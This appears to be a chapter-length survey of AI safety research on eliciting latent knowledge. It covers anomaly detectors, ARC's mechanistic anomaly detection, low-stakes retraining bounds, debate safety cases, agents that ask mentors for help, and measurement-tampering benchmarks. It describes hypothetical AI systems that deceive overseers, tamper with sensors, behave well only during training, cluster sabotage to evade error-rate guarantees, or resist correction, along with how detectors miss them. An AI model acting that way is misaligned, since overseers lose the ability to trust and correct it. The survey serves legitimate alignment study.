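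Many detectors reuse a classifier trained for another task. They measure either how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, or how unsure the classifier is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a new distribution. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. Given a random dog picture and a random familiar one, the detector rated the dog as more unusual only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network's training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, just as a human simulator can do its task without learning how a forged picture differs from a real one.

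The classifier's uncertainty can mislead in both directions. It can be high for a familiar photograph that contains several objects and low for a new kind of object that the classifier labels wrongly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 percent of the new images. In the vault, a human simulator would assign a 99.99 percent probability to the diamond being there during the theft with the fast screen, so a detector that flagged uncertain answers would miss that theft.

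Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even a simple classifier trained on both familiar and new images, using features from the largest model Li and colleagues tried, ranked more than 5 percent of pairs of one familiar and one new image the wrong way round. They treat this as a limit on any detector that uses those features, although a more flexible classifier might do better.

The owner could also train a detector on examples of what it should flag. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then classed bottles and cans as "something else", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A detector trained on staged tampering might similarly catch only tampering much like the staged examples.

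A more direct approach is to model the distribution $P$ and flag whatever is improbable under it. But this flags rare cases, which may not be new. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector treats cases at −2 and 2 alike because they are equally improbable under the first curve. But the case at 2 is about 7 times as likely under the new distribution as under the familiar one, while the case at −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. In the vault, such a detector might flag burglars who come through the skylight, even though they occur under $P$.

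### Limits on learning a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector of unfamiliar cases can be learned from familiar cases alone in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no learning method succeeds for every pair of familiar and new distributions.

One obstacle is that a quiet night and a theft with the fast screen might produce exactly the same video. A detector that uses only the video would then have to accept both or flag both. Which choice causes fewer errors depends on the share of such videos that come from thefts. The training cases come from quiet nights, so they don't show what share to expect.

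Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even when the two distributions never produce the same input. For ordinary feed-forward networks, they show that success across all such pairs is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital video meets this condition, but there are too many possible videos for that to help much.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a weaker kind of learning, in which the amount of data needed can depend on the distribution. They prove that even this can fail when the training distribution and the distribution of new cases never produce the same input. However much data the learner has, a gap between training cases could contain unseen cases from the training distribution or new cases that it should flag.

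They also show that learning is possible if new cases are always more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training case and flag the rest. It never accepts a new case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the owner can work out in advance how many training cases are enough.

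These results don't rule out a good detector for a particular vault, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have helpful properties of this kind. But the owner would need a measure of distance that puts tampering far from normal nights. Comparing videos wouldn't provide one, because the video of a theft with the fast screen looks the same as the video of a quiet night.

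### Comparing the reasons for a forecast

In November 2022, ARC proposed comparing the reasons behind the predictor's forecasts instead of the inputs. In trusted cases, the diamond almost always looks safe because it is safe, and the predictor often forecasts a video that shows it in place. In such a video, millions of pixels have to form a picture of a diamond, the views from different cameras have to match, and the picture has to stay the same from frame to frame. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to identify what in the predictor's computation produces this very specific pattern, then checks whether the same thing produces it for a new plan.

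The explanation has to be about the network's weights and inputs. The predictor forecasts a stable diamond because training made it accurate and real diamonds stay where they are, but this doesn't explain how it computed a particular forecast. An explanation of the computation might be that the predictor tracks an object whose position changes only when something moves it. That explanation would still apply on the night of the paper streamers, so the method should not flag them.

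In the simplest version, each case in which the diamond looks safe has exactly one reason. Let $p_k$ be the share of such trusted cases that are due to reason $k$, so that the shares add up to 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Explain the pattern on the trusted cases, which gives the list of reasons and their shares.
2. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ above the total share of bad reasons, such as tampering. (It is separate from the reporter's error rate $\varepsilon$.)
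3. Call a set $S$ of reasons *plausibly good* if it accounts for nearly all the trusted cases, meaning that $\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ge 1-\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$.
4. For a new plan that makes the diamond look safe, find the reason, and flag the plan if any plausibly good set leaves that reason out.

The owner doesn't have to know which reasons are bad. The set of all good reasons has a share of at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$, so it is one of the plausibly good sets. If a plan passes, its reason belongs to every plausibly good set, including this one, so the reason is good and the diamond really is safe. The argument holds even if the new plan does not come from $P$, as long as the explanation is correct.

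### A worked example

Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.1 percent. The owner could support this choice by inspecting 3,000 trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe and finding no tampering. The diamond looks safe for four reasons:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Share that the other reasons explain | Result for a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70 percent | 30 percent | Passes |
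| Ordinary means stop a thief | 29.94 percent | 70.06 percent | Passes |
| A rare defence stops a thief | 0.05 percent | 99.95 percent | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01 percent | 99.99 percent | Flagged |

A plausibly good set must account for at least 99.9 percent of the cases. Every such set therefore includes the first two reasons, which together account for 99.94 percent. It may include or leave out each of the other two, so there are four plausibly good sets. Tampering and the rare defence are each missing from two of them, so the procedure flags both.

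Excluding only reason $k$ leaves a share of $1-p_k$, so the procedure flags a plan exactly when its reason has a share of $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ or less. It therefore cannot distinguish a rare good reason from a rare bad one.

The procedure rarely raises false alarms on new cases from the training distribution. It flags 6 in 10,000 of the cases in which the diamond looks safe, and 5 of those 6 are false alarms. But if a stronger AI uses the rare defence on one night in five, the procedure raises a false alarm on each of those nights.

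A lower threshold can help. If 10,000 inspections find no tampering, the owner can set $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ to 0.03 percent, and the rare defence then passes while tampering does not. But more inspections don't help with a defence that never occurs in the trusted cases, because its share of those cases is zero, the same as that of a new kind of tampering.

The results also depend on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose it splits the ordinary means of stopping a thief into 300 equally common methods, each with a share of just under 0.1 percent. The procedure now flags almost 30 percent of normal cases. ARC's extreme example has a threshold of one in a billion and a billion equally common reasons for the diamond to stay put. ARC considers such false alarms manageable because the owner can lower the threshold or have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often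 as they do in the trusted cases.

A reason also cannot be an arbitrary collection of cases. Otherwise, one could always make a plausibly good set by leaving out the case in question, and the procedure would flag everything. ARC therefore wants reasons to behave like the terms of a sum, which one can include or leave out but not redefine for each case. In a real network, several mechanisms may contribute to one forecast. The procedure would then measure how much of the forecast each plausibly good part of the explanation accounts for, and use the lowest figure.

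### Good plans that work for new reasons

In the discussion of ARC's proposal, the commenter Vaniver objected that people will usually want a powerful AI to do things for unusual reasons. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Paul Christiano, who wrote the proposal, replied that the patient may *stay healthy* for a new reason, as long as they *look healthy on camera* for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy. The method would have to allow changes in what makes the patient healthy but not in how the patient's health affects the camera image.

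ARC sees no way to draw this line with a single sensor, but it suggests a repair that uses two sensors with a common cause, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted cases, the sensors agree because both respond to the diamond being in place, and the method now explains this agreement instead of a single reading. It flags a new plan if it finds a partial explanation that accounts for nearly all the agreement on trusted cases and for each of the two new readings separately, but not for the agreement between the new readings. If a new defence stops the thief, no such partial explanation exists, so the plan passes. To account for the new readings, a partial explanation would need the step from the defence to a safe diamond, and it already contains the steps from a safe diamond to matching readings, so it would account for the new agreement too. If a thief has rigged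 both sensors, a partial explanation can include the effect on each sensor but leave out that the same thief rigged both. The new agreement is then unexplained, so the method flags the plan. ARC considered the repair plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until it had worked out how explanations would behave.

Restricted ELK doesn't need the repair, because it only has to warn that the guarantee may not apply, whereas the full problem requires an honest answer about the new defence. ARC similarly suggests that for AI systems that behave well only during training, it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar case and have people examine it. With each false alarm, the owner still either gives up a plan that might have worked or has to check it.

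### What counts as an explanation

The procedure begins with an explanation, and in 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of one. ARC wanted something weaker than a proof, because nobody expects to prove that the diamonds stay in place in a complicated predictor's output. It had in mind something like the informal arguments that mathematicians use to estimate things they can't prove.

For example, about one in 14 whole numbers near a million is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two places later is prime, both would be prime about one time in 190. But any prime of that size is odd, so the number two places later is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about one in 95. Other facts, such as which numbers are multiples of three, change the estimate again. This kind of argument starts from the assumption that things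 are independent, and anyone can revise it by pointing out a connection.

ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* posed the problem of making this kind of reasoning precise. The hope was that a solution would mathematically define a "mechanistic anomaly" (Filan 2023, introducing an interview with Mark Xu).

Without a definition, it is hard to say what would count as a failure. In the discussion of ARC's proposal, Ramana Kumar objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone but forecasts a safe-looking diamond for the usual reason. Kumar argued that this is impossible, because the usual explanation does not apply if the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano answered that one could look for a predictor that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no argument of the required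 kind separates them. Once the method exists, researchers could also test it on networks where they have planted a second mechanism.

Christiano also asked whether it is always possible to tell two mechanisms apart. A simple test for primes checks whether $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime $n$ passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes for every $x$. A number can therefore pass the test through two mechanisms, one of which is a kind of coincidence. A small change to the test separates them efficiently. Christiano knew of no clear example where efficient separation was impossible, but had no general argument that it must be possible.

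### The search for explanations

Even with a definition, someone would have to find the explanation inside a large network. ARC wrote in 2022 that there was "a good chance that it won't be possible". It took some comfort in the fact that its hardest examples would defeat any approach to ELK, not just this one, because in those examples training probably couldn't produce an honest reporter even from correct labels.

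ARC has since worked on a simpler test of whether someone understands a computation, which is to calculate a network's average output from its weights. The usual way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs, but this doesn't explain the result. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some *mechanistic* method does at least as well as sampling when averaged over random networks of that type. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic" either. Roughly, the method must never rely on the assumption that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. The owner's test of 10,000 cases is not mechanistic, because the owner infers the error rate on unseen cases from the cases in the test.

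The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2 for the average score of all the numbers. A mechanistic method might start from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Correcting only for the checked numbers, whose scores add up to 200, then gives an estimate of $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002. If the presumption is wrong, this estimate could be very poor. ARC hopes that in such a case there is a further argument that explains why the presumption is wrong and corrects the estimate.

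The main published result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. At each layer they keep only the distribution's averages, covariances and some higher-order terms that measure how far it departs from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth, they prove that their best method can reach a sufficiently high accuracy with less computation than sampling, and that the saving grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling across computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs, which matters if those outputs are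 failures.

A trained predictor is much harder to explain because its weights are not random. Training gave them structure, and that structure is why the predictor forecasts stable diamonds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to identify the structure and add it to the calculation, but says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of doing this. Reading the structure from the finished weights may be infeasible, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what it does. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training.

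Mechanistic anomaly detection itself has advanced less. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, a personal account, Mike Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well at all. Other researchers have built practical detectors under the same name, but in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found none that was effective across all the models and tasks they tried.

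Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and still expects the search for explanations to be the main bottleneck. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50 percent likely that finding the explanation takes not much more effort than training the network did. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

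## Retraining on new cases and asking for help

When an alarm goes off for an unfamiliar plan, the owner can try to find out what the plan does, label the case and retrain the reporter. If the labels are right, $P$ then includes cases of the new kind. But the reporter may give wrong answers until then, so this works only if those answers can't do too much harm.

### When no single decision matters much

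In 2021, Christiano described a *low-stakes* setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much and people keep retraining the system as its inputs change. Suppose the vault holds a million small gems instead of one diamond, and each plan puts a single gem at risk. The most that one decision can cost, $\rho$, is then one gem. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system that decides as its owner would want, below a constant times

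$$\rho k\sqrt T.$$

With $\rho=1$, $k=10$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, and leaving out the constant, the bound is 10,000 gems, or 1 percent of the worst possible loss. For 100 million decisions, it would be 0.1 percent, because $\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than $T$. The bound is uninformative when the delay is long. If $k$ is 1,000, the bound for a million decisions is a million gems, which is everything in the vault.

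The inputs may change in any way during this time, because the bound doesn't assume a fixed distribution. But it limits only the total number of gems lost, so if the system has lost 2,000 halfway through, the bound still allows it to lose the next 8,000 in a row.

### How the bound arises

Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and makes only aligned decisions afterwards. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. The total loss is then

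$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

This works because being aligned after step $t$ is the same as being aligned from step $t+1$, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the difference between a fully aligned history and the actual one. If a decision causes harm that appears years later, that harm therefore counts in full at the step when the system makes the decision.

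The $\sqrt T$ comes from a standard result about gradient descent on convex losses. A loss is convex if its value midway between two settings of the system's parameters is never more than the average of its values at those settings. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting parameters to the best fixed ones, $G$ the steepest slope of the loss, and $\eta$ the size of each training step. The total loss beyond that of the best fixed parameters is at most

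$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

The first term is large when the steps are small, because the system learns slowly, and the second is large when the steps are large, because the system overreacts to each case. Choosing $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$ balances them and gives $DG\sqrt T$. Christiano works through only the case $k=1$ and expects longer delays to give similar results.

Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano argues heuristically for a similar bound. He reasons that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, that should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. But if training can't find the direct translator, a reporter could do as well as the best one that training can find and still be wrong about many thefts.

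The argument also assumes that the training signal is correct on average. Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since it may depend on facts that take years to emerge. Low stakes remove the problem of changing inputs but not this difficulty, which Christiano treats separately.

### What retraining does to a reporter

Suppose the winter is foggier than any in the training data, and the reporter starts to miss thefts. The owner opens the vault each morning, labels the previous night's cases and retrains the reporter on them. The labels are correct, so the reporter should start giving honest answers on foggy nights too, whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator.

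Now suppose burglars start using the fast screen and the owner labels the new cases from the video. These labels favour the human simulator, so retraining makes an honest reporter dishonest, and a shorter delay only speeds this up.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term to the bound for errors that remain after training. If the system still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the total loss is at most a constant times

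$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T.$$

If $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1 percent, the new term adds 1,000 gems to the 10,000 in the example. The two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, at 100,000 gems each, and the remaining errors dominate after that. More retraining doesn't reduce these errors if they come from wrong labels.

Later inspection can correctly label only the plans that the vault carries out. If the reporter wrongly condemns a good plan and the owner rejects it, the owner has no result to inspect. Christiano assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that it makes sense to ask what each option would have led to. In the vault, this would mean occasionally carrying out a plan that the reporter has condemned. The owner might accept that risk for one gem but is unlikely to accept it for the diamond.

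### Making the stakes low

Designers can sometimes make the stakes low by controlling the setting an AI works in. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

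Training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a model of a human judge decides who wins. Training continues while the AI is in use. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their error rate measures accuracy rather than whether the answers match the system's knowledge.

They assume that sabotaging the research takes at least $Z$ bad actions, and argue that a low enough error rate makes that many unlikely in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent and $Z$ is 5. The AI then takes an average of one bad action per run, and if errors are independent, five or more occur in about 0.4 percent of runs. But an AI that took five bad actions in one run out of five and none in the rest would have the same error rate, and could sabotage 20 percent of runs. Resetting the datacentre keeps bad actions from accumulating across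 runs, but doesn't by itself prevent them from clustering within one.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. They expect that getting good human judgments will be among the hardest parts. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would remain. This is partly why they limit the AI to research questions that don't involve value judgments, where they expect less human bias.

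Low stakes don't make a system harmless either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great damage in such a world if people didn't understand the steps, because things could get worse a little at a time.

### When one decision can do irreversible harm

If the owner puts the diamond back, and it is worth as much as a million gems, then $\rho$ is 1,000,000. With the same $k$ and $T$, the bound is 10 billion gems, or 10,000 times what the vault holds. Retraining the reporter after the theft doesn't bring back the diamond. A powerful AI might also prevent the correction by corrupting the training process or seizing control of resources before anyone retrains it. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings. The company could not tolerate a few errors, and it could no longer rely on retraining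 to keep the error rate low as the inputs change.

They suggest checking and training on candidate actions before the system carries any out. A mistake would then do little harm, and the system could generate many candidates to reduce the risk further. Buhl and colleagues don't think this would fully solve the problem. In the vault, someone would still have to label a candidate theft correctly without seeing its outcome.

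Trial and error can't solve the problem, as a simple example shows. An agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent can't go back. Without other information, no learning method can do better than guessing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They note that some standard measures of success don't detect this failure, because they compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from where it is. An agent behind the wrong door gets a perfect score, since nothing it does makes any difference.

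### Asking a mentor

Instead of guessing, an agent could ask someone who knows which door is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never observes how risky its actions are, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. A low average risk is not enough, because a risk of one in 10,000 at each of 10,000 steps gives about a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's *total* risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to ask about a shrinking share of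 its decisions.

Their main assumption is *local generalisation*. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant. An action that the mentor chose in one situation is therefore nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, the agent asks 1,000 times, and $L$ is 1. At least 90 percent of the sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000, but there are about 450,000 of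 them. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, although the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any method whose share of requests shrinks towards zero will almost certainly fail in some cases like this one.

The problem can be solved if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent runs an ordinary learning method, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks the mentor for help, which limits the harm from each mistake. For example, if the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds a risk of at most one in 100,000, the total added risk is at most 0.2 percent.

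The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions permanently change their situation. If the total chance of catastrophe approaches zero, even a catastrophe that eliminates all future reward reduces average reward by only a small fraction. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while needing less and less help in a setting with unlimited possible situations and no resets.

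### How many requests?

The number of requests depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method in the 2024 paper needs at most $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ requests, and the one in the 2025 paper needs at most $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows both limits for a million decisions.

| Dimensions | Share of decisions that need help, 2024 method | Share that need help, 2025 method | Decisions before the 2025 share falls to 1 percent |
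|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 3 percent | 100 million |
| 10 | 72 percent | 53 percent | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 97 percent | 93 percent | $10^{404}$ |

The numbers grow quickly because the agent has to cover the space of situations with examples. At a spacing of 0.1, a line of length 1 needs about 10 examples, a square 100 and a ten-dimensional cube 10 billion. The 2025 bound on the agent's extra risk shrinks as slowly as the share of cases in which the agent asks for help, so it is also weak in high dimensions.

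These are upper limits, so a real agent might need much less help. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected in advance could improve the bounds significantly. In the vault, the reporter's labelled cases could serve as those examples, but only near the situations they cover.

The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Comparing videos would not be enough, since a theft with the fast screen produces the same video as a quiet night. Local generalisation fails too, because these identical videos require opposite decisions. The 2025 paper gives a similar example with X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 millimetres, the agent needs a measure of distance that separates spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres.

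Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor is a person who watches the video and approves the theft, an agent that does the same has no extra risk by this measure, even though the diamond is gone.

### Agents that ask or stop

Experiments with simpler agents give mixed results. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level.

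Several sophisticated methods for deciding when to ask did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that had wandered for a long time were more likely to get help. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. In the vault, a wrong approval might end the game at once.

An agent without a mentor can decline to act. Plaut and Liaw proved in 2026 that an agent can learn when to do this if it has a safe fallback, its situations come independently from a fixed distribution, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent always declines beyond a certain distance from familiar situations, and gradually learns which situations to avoid within that distance. The reward condition rules out cases where a disastrous plan is only slightly less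 familiar than a safe one.

Language models can stop when needed without becoming much less helpful. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, the test doesn't show whether the option to quit caused the improvement or whether any reminder about safety would have had the same effect.

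An agent with bad aims might avoid asking or stopping. Plaut accepts this objection, but intends the method as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one. A human simulator has the same problem even without bad aims, because it is confident about the theft with the fast screen and so has no reason to ask.

### Can flagging replace honest answers?

A separate detector avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on the reporter to ask for help. In 2022, Christiano argued that flagging an unfamiliar case may be enough for some purposes. ARC gives the example of an AI that predicts videos but whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Once in use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. If a detector flags the moment when the AI starts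 to reason differently, people can shut the AI down and retrain it on that case.

Here the unfamiliar behaviour is the problem, so people lose little by stopping it. They can also learn the right answer, at least if they survive the interruption, because the camera later shows what the AI should have predicted. Christiano argued that ELK is different because it requires correct answers outside the training distribution. The owner wants to know whether a flagged plan is a new defence or new tampering, and the camera will not show which it is.

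The owner could stop trying to tell genuine defences from disguised thefts and refuse every flagged plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that familiar plans protect the diamond 99 percent of the time, and unfamiliar plans that are genuine defences protect it 99.9 percent of the time. Refusing all unfamiliar plans then saves more diamonds than it loses only if more than about 0.9 percent of them are disguised thefts. To find out whether the share is that high, the owner would need honest answers or some other way to recognise disguised thefts.

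Refusal is less of a drawback if the alarm responds only to the reasons why the diamond looks safe. ARC points out that an AI could then use plans that nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. But the alarm may still flag a clever new defence.

Christiano and colleagues raised a wider objection in 2021. If plans that people can't understand are very effective, people may have strong incentives to use them, and someone may do so despite the risk. An owner who refuses every unfamiliar plan may do worse than a competitor who accepts them, at least until one of those plans goes wrong.

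Flagging can also fail against the deceptive AI. Christiano mentions that even a temporary shutdown could sometimes cause a catastrophe, and that people sometimes can't supervise the flagged cases well enough to retrain on them. The second problem is especially serious for a reporter. Without an alarm, the person in the earlier example was 99.99 percent sure that the diamond was there. Suppose half of all flagged cases involve a rigged camera, and the burglar still has a 10 percent chance of success. The person should now be $0.9/(0.9+0.1\times0.5)$, or about 95 percent, sure. That is enough doubt to justify an investigation, but the person still can't tell whether this plan is a theft.

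If the investigation misses a theft and the owner labels the plan as safe, retraining adds the plan to $P$. Similar thefts then become familiar, so the alarm may no longer go off.

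## Experiments on honesty beyond the training cases

The error bound doesn't cover cases that $P$ never produces, but researchers can measure how often a reporter is wrong about such cases by testing trained models on them. They need a model with knowledge that is missing from the training labels, and they need to know the right answers themselves. Later experiments follow the design of two studies from 2023.

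### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, models the vault with short Python programs. Each program creates a list that represents the vault and contains a diamond. A protector and a robber run a few commands, which may remove the diamond, add decoys or replace parts of the vault. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a list of the contents.

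All three measurements normally indicate a diamond when it is still there, but they can also do so when it is gone. In one example, the protector adds an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks to always give the expected result, and the robber then takes the diamond.

Roger and colleagues wrote templates for 29 easy and 76 hard kinds of action. Only the hard kinds can make all three measurements look good when the diamond is gone. The 5,000 *trusted* cases use only easy actions, so their measurements can serve as correct labels. Another 20,000 *untrusted* cases use both kinds. In 10 percent of these, all three measurements look good although the diamond is gone.

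The predictor was a small language model trained to predict the measurements in both sets. The researchers then tried to turn it into a detector that could tell real successes from fake ones. They gave it no true labels for untrusted cases, so a detector that answered "Will all three measurements look good?" would fit the trusted cases as well as one that answered "Is the diamond there?"

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always rates the fake success higher scores 0.

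The simplest approach was to train on the trusted cases alone. Four techniques that also used the untrusted cases did better on the code vault, and the best scored 0.93. For that technique, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to distinguish trusted cases from ones where the measurements disagreed, a sign of failed tampering. They then applied the probe to cases where all three measurements looked good.

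The ceiling was a detector trained on the true labels of untrusted cases. It is unclear how close the best technique came to this ceiling. Roger and colleagues write in their results that no technique came close on the code vault, but they write in their discussion that some techniques almost matched the ceiling.

They also tested the detectors on programs that used only actions left out of both training sets. The scores were similar to those for familiar actions, which suggests that a detector can sometimes catch new tricks. But the same people wrote the new and familiar actions in the same style, so these tricks may not have been very new.

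### Where the same techniques failed

The other three datasets gave weaker results.

| Dataset | What the trusted cases contain | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Programs with easy actions | The diamond is gone but all measurements look good | Four techniques clearly beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | Simple stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI misses its target but deceives the auditor | Some techniques beat the simple ones but fell far short of the ceiling |
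| Text properties | Texts that a language model edits according to simple rules | The wrong rules produce the expected changes | The best technique beat the simple ones but fell short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Functions of up to four lines | A longer function passes every test but is wrong | No technique beat the simple ones |

In the stories, a probe trained only on trusted cases with correct labels scored well below 0.5 on the new cases, which is worse than guessing. It tended to rate fake profits above real ones.

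Even the best technique failed when the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. They suggest that the probe may have learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether there was any. A human simulator makes the same mistake, so it misses successful tampering, which leaves the overseer nothing to find.

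Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the techniques failed on the last two datasets because of real weaknesses or because those datasets were unrealistic. Neither dataset contains failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. On the function dataset, the model also struggled to predict the measurements, and even training on true labels gave poor results.

### Alice and Bob

In the other founding study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, the models accept sums whose first digit is one too high and choose a region's largest city as its capital. The researchers combined 12 such datasets with eight models to produce 96 "quirky" models.

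A model that answers as Bob may still represent the right answer internally. A probe trained on Bob's prompts using the true answers scored 0.862 on new cases, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts, so nearly all the information about the right answer was still present in the model.

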